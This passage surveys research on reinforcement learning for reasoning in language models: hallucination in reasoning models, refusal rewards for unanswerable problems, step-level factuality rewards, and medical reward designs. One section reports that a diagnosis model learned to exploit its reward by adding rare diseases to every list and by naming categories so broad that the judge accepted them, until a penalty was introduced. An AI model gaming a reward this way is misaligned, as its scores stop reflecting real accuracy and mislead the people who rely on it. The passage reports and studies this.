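A plausible explanation is that the base model already had the ability to reason better and that many different rewards could bring it out. Consistent with this, MATH500 had already reached 76.4 and HumanEval 83.5 with only 1,000 chat prompts, while AlpacaEval stood at 34.8 and kept rising with more prompts. The larger sets also involved more training steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data. The results on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also fit, if that model had little untapped ability for either reward to bring out. Its MATH500 score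 rose only from 43.6 to 46.8 with the mathematics check and to 47.2 with chat training.

The first two criteria still describe a real difference in how much of the response the developer specifies. They don't predict whether the model already had the ability or where else the gains will appear, because those also depend on the starting model and the training prompts.

### Better reasoning and more false claims

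A reward for the final answer does not measure the accuracy of the rest of the response, where reasoning models often do worse. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore to compare two reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length, on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model's answer.

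| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

The share of unsupported claims was about 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 percentage points higher for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B did give more supported claims as well, but DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer. The judge preferred the less accurate model's answers in both pairs, so a reward based on such a judge might not correct the problem.

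*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) tested models on shorter questions and again found the reasoning models less accurate. DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 45.2% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On HaluEval, where the model chooses the correct one of two answers, V3 scored 70.6%, R1 scored 51.8%, and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, scored 29.6%. Random choices would score 50%, so QwQ-32B's score suggests that it often failed to give a usable choice, in addition to any factual errors.

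None of these comparisons shows that learning to reason caused the errors. DeepSeek-R1 differs from DeepSeek-V3 in several stages of training, including imitation. Yu, Li and colleagues reviewed 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) and found none in which a single specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability under matched conditions. They also describe a comparison of 12 pairs of models, in which all four reasoning models trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts on two sets of factual questions, while all three trained by reinforcement learning alone did worse on TriviaQA. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes this as a sign that incomplete training causes the errors, but the models also differed in data, rewards and algorithms.

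Comparisons within one model suggest that reasoning itself is not the cause. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought. On TriviaQA, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning corrected Qwen3-8B's answer to 11.7% of the questions and turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 7.5%, a net gain of 4.2 points. When asked which country administers Christmas Island, one model correctly answered Australia without reasoning, but answered the United Kingdom after reasoning about British territories. Some of the newly wrong answers are probably due to chance, because the model samples its answers and would sometimes give different ones if asked twice in the same mode.

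More reasoning makes little difference to how often models hallucinate. In *HalluWorld* (2026), a test in which a simulated world fixes the facts, GPT-5.5's error rate was 4.8% both with reasoning turned off and at the highest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% to 8.1%, with most of the increase in questions about causes. *PhantomBench* (2026) found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, but no increase when a model was given a larger reasoning budget. If the amount of reasoning doesn't explain why reasoning models hallucinate more, differences in training are a more likely cause.

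### Refusals lost and regained

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, come closer to isolating an effect of training, because they tested the same four models before and after using PPO to train them on competition mathematics problems. They gave the models questions with no answer and told them to say "I don't know" if they did not know. Refusal rates still fell for every model, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards.

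All the training problems had answers, so a refusal never earned a reward. In one test problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a board and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1. The test version omits this detail, so the erased number cannot be determined, but a trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

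As a remedy, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which the model o3-mini wrote by deleting a necessary detail or making it vague. A refusal earned a reward of 1 on these problems and 0 on the rest. The table compares training without and with these unanswerable problems.

| Model | Refused, unanswerable mathematics | Refused, unanswerable factual questions | Correct, MATH-500 | Correct, AMC 2023 |
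|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The change raised refusals in the three larger models above their original levels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up declining 85% of the unanswerable mathematics problems, compared with 30% originally. The smallest model hardly changed on mathematics and needed 30% unanswerable problems to learn to refuse.

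The loss on AMC 2023, which had 40 problems in this test, was larger than on MATH-500. The reward could produce such a loss because a model that cannot tell whether a problem has an answer sometimes earns more by refusing. Refusing earns 0.1 on average, since one problem in ten is unanswerable, while answering earns 0.9 times the chance of being right. Refusing therefore earns more whenever that chance is below about 11%. The labels also add some noise. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's problems and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

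The refusals carried over from mathematics to factual questions, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a habit of wording. But the answerable test questions were all mathematical, so a model that declined most factual questions would also have scored well.

The two aims conflict here because of what the reward omits. A small change to the training problems removed most of the conflict.

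### Scoring each step of the reasoning

Li and Ng propose a remedy that gives up the open route. When they examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, they traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks each sentence of the chain of thought against a supplied text, such as passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores +1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The reward is:

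reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + average sentence score

A correct response with two supported sentences, one contradicted and one neutral thus earns 1.25. GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage per response, as usual. FSPO then reverses the sign of that advantage for any sentence whose accuracy doesn't match it:

| Sentence | Response with advantage +1 | Response with advantage −1 |
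|---|---|---|
| Supported | +1 | +1 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Contradicted | −1 | −1 |

Ordinary GRPO makes a false statement more likely when it appears in a successful response. FSPO makes such a statement less likely and reinforces true statements even when the final answer is wrong. Neutral sentences, including remarks such as "Wait", receive credit based on the response as a whole. Ren and colleagues' KnowRL also rewards facts in the reasoning, but it gives every token of a response the same credit.

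Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions with supporting passages and 8,000 mathematics problems, using the ordinary answer reward for the mathematics problems.

| Starting model | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% → 75.5% | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.6% → 74.7% | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.1% → 68.3% | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% |

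Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions would account for part of these gains. A fairer test on Qwen2.5-7B compared FSPO with two versions of GRPO trained on the same data, one with the answer reward alone and one with both rewards but no sign reversals. FSPO did better than both on MATH-500 and HaluEval. The HaluEval result is evidence that sentence-level credit helps. The advantage in mathematics is harder to explain, because the sentence checks did not apply to those problems.

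FSPO can only be used on subjects where a reliable text exists for every question. Like other precision rewards, it could lead a model to fill its reasoning with true but useless sentences. It may also discourage a model from considering a wrong possibility before rejecting it, because a checker can mark the sentence that raises it as contradicted. HaluEval scores stopped improving beyond 2,000 factual training questions, and with 8,000 the mathematics score fell. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies a similar step-level reward to small reasoning models.

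Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead change which responses are compared. Their method, MARGO, puts six responses with reasoning and two without into the same GRPO group, and rewards only the answer and its format. If two of the six reasoned answers and both direct answers are right, each wrong reasoned answer gets an advantage of −1, ignoring the small format bonus. In a group of only the six reasoned answers, it would get −0.71. The penalty is therefore larger when reasoning leads to a wrong answer on a question the model could have answered correctly without it, even though the reward doesn't assess the reasoning itself.

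On Qwen3-8B, MARGO raised average accuracy over six sets of factual questions from 27.6% to 29.6%, compared with 27.9% for ordinary GRPO with reasoning. Mathematics scores also rose slightly. The method depended on training questions for which reasoning made a clear difference. On Qwen3-4B, training on randomly selected questions left TriviaQA accuracy at 46.1%, the same as before training, while training on questions chosen this way raised it to 49.1%.

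## Reinforcement learning for reasoning in a specialised field

A correct answer in mathematics depends mostly on inference, and a program can usually check it. Medical answers also depend on facts about diseases, drugs and the patient, and many medical questions, such as how to manage a complicated case, have no single reference answer. Doctors often reason from probabilities. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) therefore proposes judging each step by whether it is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, rather than by strict logic.

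Some medical answers can be checked exactly. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) rewards a medical calculation if the result is within 1% of the reference value. *MedCalc-R1* (2026) adds a separate reward of +1 or −1 based on whether a stronger language model judges that the model recalled the right formula.

A model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% were correct. *PRO-Step* (2026) studied questions that a model answers by retrieving documents. After training that judged responses only by their final answer, 40.3% of the correct responses contained at least one flawed step.

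In medicine, a flaw in reasoning that makes no difference to one patient can harm the next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that a correct decision about a drug may depend on having first checked the patient's kidney function, allergies and other medicines. A model that skips these checks will still be right whenever they would have found no problem.

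### One clinical question, scored four ways

Suppose the question is: "Minutes after eating peanuts, a man's face swells, he starts to wheeze and his blood pressure drops. Which drug should he get first?" The right answer is adrenaline. Here are two invented responses, each with four claims before the answer:

| Response recommending adrenaline | Response recommending an antihistamine |
|---|---|
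| This is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction (true) | This is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction (true) |
| Adrenaline raises blood pressure (true) | The body releases histamine in such a reaction (true) |
| Adrenaline opens the airways (true) | Histamine contributes to the swelling (true) |
| It works by blocking histamine receptors (false) | Antihistamines block histamine receptors (true) |

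Adrenaline and antihistamines act on different receptors. The reasoning in the antihistamine response contains no false claim, but it leaves out that antihistamines act too slowly and do little for breathing or blood pressure.

Suppose also that the adrenaline response has 120 tokens, the antihistamine response has 80, and the target is 80. The length reward below is 1 − d/200, where d is the absolute difference in tokens between the response's length and the target.

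| Reward | Adrenaline | Antihistamine | Response reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 1 | 0 | Adrenaline |
| Share of true claims | 0.75 | 1 | Antihistamine |
| Length | 0.80 | 1 | Antihistamine |
| Sum of all three | 2.55 | 2.00 | Adrenaline |

The second row covers only the claims before the answer. If the checker also counts the recommendation as a claim, each response has four true claims out of five, and the scores are equal.

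With only two responses, the GRPO update doesn't depend on how far apart their rewards are. The combined reward therefore produces the same update as rewarding the final answer alone, and it makes the false claim about histamine receptors more likely.

The combined reward helps more if the group contains a better response. Suppose a third response also recommends adrenaline in 120 tokens but makes only true claims. It scores 2.80 and gets an advantage of +1.05, compared with +0.30 for the flawed adrenaline response and −1.35 for the antihistamine one. If the reward were based on the final answer alone, both adrenaline responses would get +0.71.

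The weights also affect which response scores higher. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) uses a weighted combination of answer, reasoning and length for questions about medical images. In the example, weights of 0.1 for the answer, 0.6 for true claims and 0.3 for length would give the antihistamine response 0.90 and the flawed adrenaline response 0.79.

Giving each sentence its own credit, as FSPO does, would discourage the false claim about receptors. But it would not penalise the reasoning in the antihistamine response, because its error is an omission. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test for models that check medical reasoning, therefore counts missing prerequisite reasoning as an error, along with false facts, flawed logic and contradictions with the case.

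### Rewarding correctness and length

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-U1*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on several kinds of medical question, without a prior imitation stage. The reward combines three terms:

format = +1 if the response uses the required tags, otherwise −1

correctness = +1 if the answer is right, otherwise −1

length = 1 − |tokens − target| / α, kept between −1 and 1

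As in L1, the user can request a length, and α sets how quickly the reward falls as the response's length moves away from that request. No term in the reward depends on whether the reasoning is true.

For multiple-choice questions and calculations, a program checks the option or the number. Open answers are harder to check. The researchers first tried BLEU, a measure of shared wording, but it scored a short answer stating a ratio at only 0.01 because the reference was a full sentence. They then chose the average of an exact-match score and Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, and counted an answer as correct if this average was above a threshold.

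Shared wording is a poor guide to meaning. Rouge-L scores "The tumour is benign" and "the tumour is malignant" at 75% because they share three of their four words. One version of the training used Rouge-L alone, with a threshold of 40%.

The table compares Med-U1 with the untrained models and with imitation training. The multiple-choice figures are averages over three sets of questions.

| Test and model size | Untrained | Imitation | Med-U1 |
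|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 3B | 27.0% | 26.3% | 31.5% |
| Multiple choice, 7B | 28.8% | 32.9% | 37.8% |
| Calculations, 3B | 15.4% | 33.9% | 39.1% |
| Calculations, 7B | 22.7% | 43.3% | 57.6% |

The gains were largest on calculations, the part of medicine most like mathematics. On MEDiQ, one of the multiple-choice sets, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 53.1% to 50.8%.

The researchers then asked the smaller model for different lengths of reasoning. Accuracy peaked near 512 tokens on most tests, but longer reasoning lowered accuracy on MEDiQ. They suggest that MEDiQ questions depend more on quick recognition than on step-by-step reasoning, and that extra reasoning gives the model more chances to contradict itself or hallucinate. They tried only a limited range of lengths, so accuracy might rise again at lengths they did not try.

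### Rewarding the presence of reasoning

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ClinicalGPT-R1*, first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate synthetic reasoning based on clinical records. They then used PPO with this reward:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, then the right diagnosis | 1 |
| Reasoning, then a wrong diagnosis | 0.1 |
| No reasoning, whatever the diagnosis | 0 |

A wrong diagnosis after some reasoning therefore gets a higher reward than a correct one without any. The reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so the flawed adrenaline response would get 1 and the antihistamine response 0.1.

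Lan and colleagues tested the model on 3,500 cases from seven medical specialties. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation improved its diagnoses, and the final model did better than GPT-4o in Chinese and about as well in English. They didn't train a version with a reward for the diagnosis alone, so the results don't show whether requiring visible reasoning helped.

### Rewarding a ranked list of diagnoses

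Doctors rarely have all the evidence when they begin a diagnosis. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to diagnose diseases from tissue samples. The model first reads the patient's history and a description of how the sample looks under a microscope, lists possible diagnoses and requests further tests. It then receives the results and makes a final diagnosis.

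If the true diagnosis is in place i on a list of n, the main part of the reward is:

diagnosis reward = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

The reward is 0 if the true diagnosis is missing. The parameter τ controls how the reward depends on the length and order of the list:

| Place of the true diagnosis | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only diagnosis listed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First of three | 0.73 | 0.56 |
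| First of eight | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Third of three | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Hua and colleagues use 0.8 for the first stage, where extending a list from three diseases to eight lowers the reward only slightly, and 1.5 once test results are available. The model receives an extra 0.1 in reward if a larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judges that the requested tests could distinguish between the listed diseases.

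Even at the first stage, the formula favours listing a single diagnosis. The weights for the places on a list add up to one, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the listed diagnoses' probabilities, which can't exceed the probability of the most likely one. The trained model nevertheless listed 7.4 diagnoses on average, possibly because another part of the reward, the bonus for useful tests, encouraged longer lists.

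The next table compares versions of the reward. The simple version gives 1 whenever the true diagnosis appears on the list.

| Reward | True diagnosis on first list | Final diagnosis correct | Average length of first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.6 |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.7 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.3 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.4 |

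Changing τ between the stages improved final diagnoses by 6.8 percentage points over the simple reward, whereas neither fixed value helped much. The trained model has seven billion parameters. The untrained Qwen2.5-32B scored 49.3% on the first list and 31.4% on the final diagnosis. Another 32-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 63.6% and 48.9%. These comparisons don't show how much reinforcement learning added, because they don't include the untrained seven-billion-parameter model.

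The model also learned to exploit the reward by adding rare diseases to every list and by naming categories so broad that the judge accepted them as matches. Hua and colleagues introduced a penalty of 0.3 for diagnoses that contradicted the case or were too vague. They counted a diagnosis as too vague if it also matched most of the diseases that the original case report had considered and rejected.

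The bonus for tests depends on whether the request is plausible, regardless of whether the results improve the diagnosis. Many of the results come from a simulator that generates them from the true diagnosis and a database of typical findings, so they may point to the answer more clearly than real laboratory results would.

### Ranking by correctness, then by reasoning

A weighted sum can let good reasoning compensate for a wrong answer. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, prevent this by ranking the responses in a group. Every response with a correct answer ranks above every response with a wrong one. Among responses with the same result, a process reward model, which scores the steps of the reasoning, decides the order. The advantage depends only on the rank within a group of G responses:

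advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 / (G − 1)

In the adrenaline example with three responses, the fully true one gets +2 and the antihistamine one gets −2. If the process reward model detects the false claim, the flawed adrenaline response gets 0, so training no longer reinforces it. In larger groups with many wrong answers, the flawed response would still get a positive advantage.

Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 23,500 multiple-choice medical questions. They compared G3PO with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the answer and its format.

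| Test | Untrained | GRPO | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59.8% | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| MedMCQA | 54.2% | 57.1% | 60.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 56.5% | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 69.3% | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| Average | 60.0% | 62.7% | 65.2% |

They also tested the models on 2,242 open medical questions, and Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against lists of criteria. G3PO scored 48.1% and GRPO 45.4%. A model that learned only from the process reward model's rankings scored 19.1%.

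The medical results don't show whether the ranking itself helped, because GRPO had no access to the process scores. Pronesti and colleagues tested this in mathematics by adding process scores to GRPO's reward. With the best of three weightings, this raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 39.5%, while G3PO reached 42.1%.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the process reward model alone determines the ranking, and the best-scoring wrong response gets +2. This provides a training signal where GRPO has none, but the quality of the signal is limited by the quality of the process reward model.

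Longer training on mathematics exposed this weakness. After three times the usual number of steps, G3PO's average process score had risen from 0.64 to 0.77 and its responses had nearly doubled in length, but accuracy had fallen from 78.1% to 77.6%. Accuracy fell further under GRPO with the two rewards added together, from 76.4% to 74.8%, while the process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91. An error in the answer check is also more serious under G3PO, because no process score can raise a wrongly rejected answer above an accepted one.

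### Better recall or better reasoning

A model could score higher on a medical exam by recalling more facts or by reasoning better with the same facts. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on expert labels to separate questions that depend mainly on knowledge from those that depend mainly on reasoning. The classifier matched the experts' labels 81% of the time, and it put only 32.8% of the questions in 11 biomedical tests in the reasoning group.

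They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, and continued with different methods and questions:

| Further training | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 47.1% |
| Imitation, hard reasoning questions | 60.5% | 49.1% |
| GRPO, hard reasoning questions | 63.6% | 49.0% |
| GRPO, hard knowledge questions | 62.7% | 48.7% |

Training with GRPO on reasoning questions improved knowledge scores more than reasoning scores, and training on knowledge questions gave nearly the same result. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that reinforcement learning can improve recall of facts a model already has. The gains on reasoning questions are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

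*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores the steps in a model's reasoning. Its knowledge index is the share of steps that agree with medical textbooks, and its information gain measures how much each step helps another model predict the right answer. Reinforcement learning raised the knowledge index of Qwen2.5-7B from 49.7 to 60.2, compared with 63.4 for training by imitation.

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning steers the model away from reasoning that contains false facts. In one example, a patient loses hearing after chemotherapy. After training by imitation alone, the model attributed the loss to the drug carboplatin and described its mechanism wrongly. After further training with reinforcement learning, it correctly chose cisplatin. However, the knowledge index, like factual precision, can also rise because a model leaves out doubtful claims.

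Neither measure explains the largest gain in accuracy. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 60.0%, but the knowledge index rose only from 63.4 to 64.2 and the information gain stayed at 2.35. The model may have become better at choosing an answer at the end, which would barely change both measures because they are averaged over all steps.

One more direct way to separate recall from reasoning could be to train a model on the same questions without letting it reason. Thapa and colleagues did this for imitation learning on three medical datasets. On two, training on answers alone worked about as well as training on reasoning and answers, or better. On the third, which had the longest reasoning, accuracy on reasoning questions was 38.3% after training on answers alone and 47.1% when the training included reasoning. A similar test of reinforcement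 learning would show how much of its gain depends on written reasoning.

A gain that depends on written reasoning could still be a gain in recall, because writing about a subject can help a model retrieve a fact without inferring it from another. When Ma and Hewitt forced models to leave their reasoning empty, the models' recall of simple facts fell by 6.9% on average.

Pass@k could show whether training lets a model answer questions it couldn't answer before, but not on multiple-choice tests. With four options, random guessing gets at least one of 16 attempts right 99% of the time. Researchers would need open-ended questions and a reliable way to check the answers.

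Researchers could also supply all the relevant facts in the prompt. If the trained model still performs better than the untrained one, recall can't be the main reason. Testing both models on unfamiliar cases that depend on the same facts would show whether the improvement extends beyond the training questions.

Thapa and colleagues came closer to isolating reasoning by testing whether models could recover from a mistake. They began each response with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. On ordinary questions, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 51.9% after imitation and 52.9% after reinforcement learning. With the wrong start, it scored 32.6% after imitation and 45.2% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning thus greatly improved its ability to recover, though its ordinary score barely changed.

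This benefit wasn't consistent. In Thapa and colleagues' own GRPO run on reasoning questions, a wrong start reduced accuracy by about a fifth both before and after training. Adding wrong starts to a quarter of the imitation examples worked better, reducing the drop in accuracy to about 5%.

### Training in one field and testing in another

How much a specialised field needs its own training data depends on what the model can already do. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compiled Guru, a dataset of 92,000 problems in six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 problems from one field at a time and tested them on all six.

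Models improved readily on mathematics, programming and science problems after training in other fields, but improved little on logic, simulation and table problems unless the training included problems from the same field. Training on all six fields together worked about as well as, or better than, training on each field alone, though the mixture also contained six times as many problems.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, in which the models saw far more mathematics, programming and science. On this view, training in almost any field can elicit abilities already developed in pretraining, but models must learn new skills for less familiar fields. Training in other fields also raised scores more on easy mathematics and programming tests than on hard ones.

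Pass@k results partly support this explanation. On AIME 2024, the seven-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did in the range tested. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, both trained models solved puzzles that their base models did not.

Some of the gain on these puzzles may come from learning how to present the answer. The model trained on Guru scored 39.4%, while three other seven-billion-parameter models, trained on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less. Because the scoring gives partial credit, scores that low suggest that the other models often failed to give an answer in a usable form.

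In finance, however, models trained mainly on mathematics did about as well as models trained on all six Guru fields. On FinQA, a set of questions about the figures in company reports, the mathematics model (Open-Reasoner-Zero) scored 37.6% and the Guru model scored 34.7% at seven billion parameters. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 45.2% and 46.1%. Training in mathematics may have been enough because the questions supply most of the facts, so answering them depends largely on reading and arithmetic.

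Medical questions often require facts that the question doesn't supply, and a model specialised in mathematics did badly on them. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* gave the same medical training to Qwen2.5-7B and to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. After both models were trained to imitate medical reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.8% and the distilled model scored 38.1%. Reinforcement learning then raised Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% and lowered the distilled model to 31.5%. The gap doesn't prove that learning to reason in mathematics harms medical knowledge, because DeepSeek built the distilled model from a version of Qwen with extra mathematical pretraining, which may have had less medical knowledge from the start.
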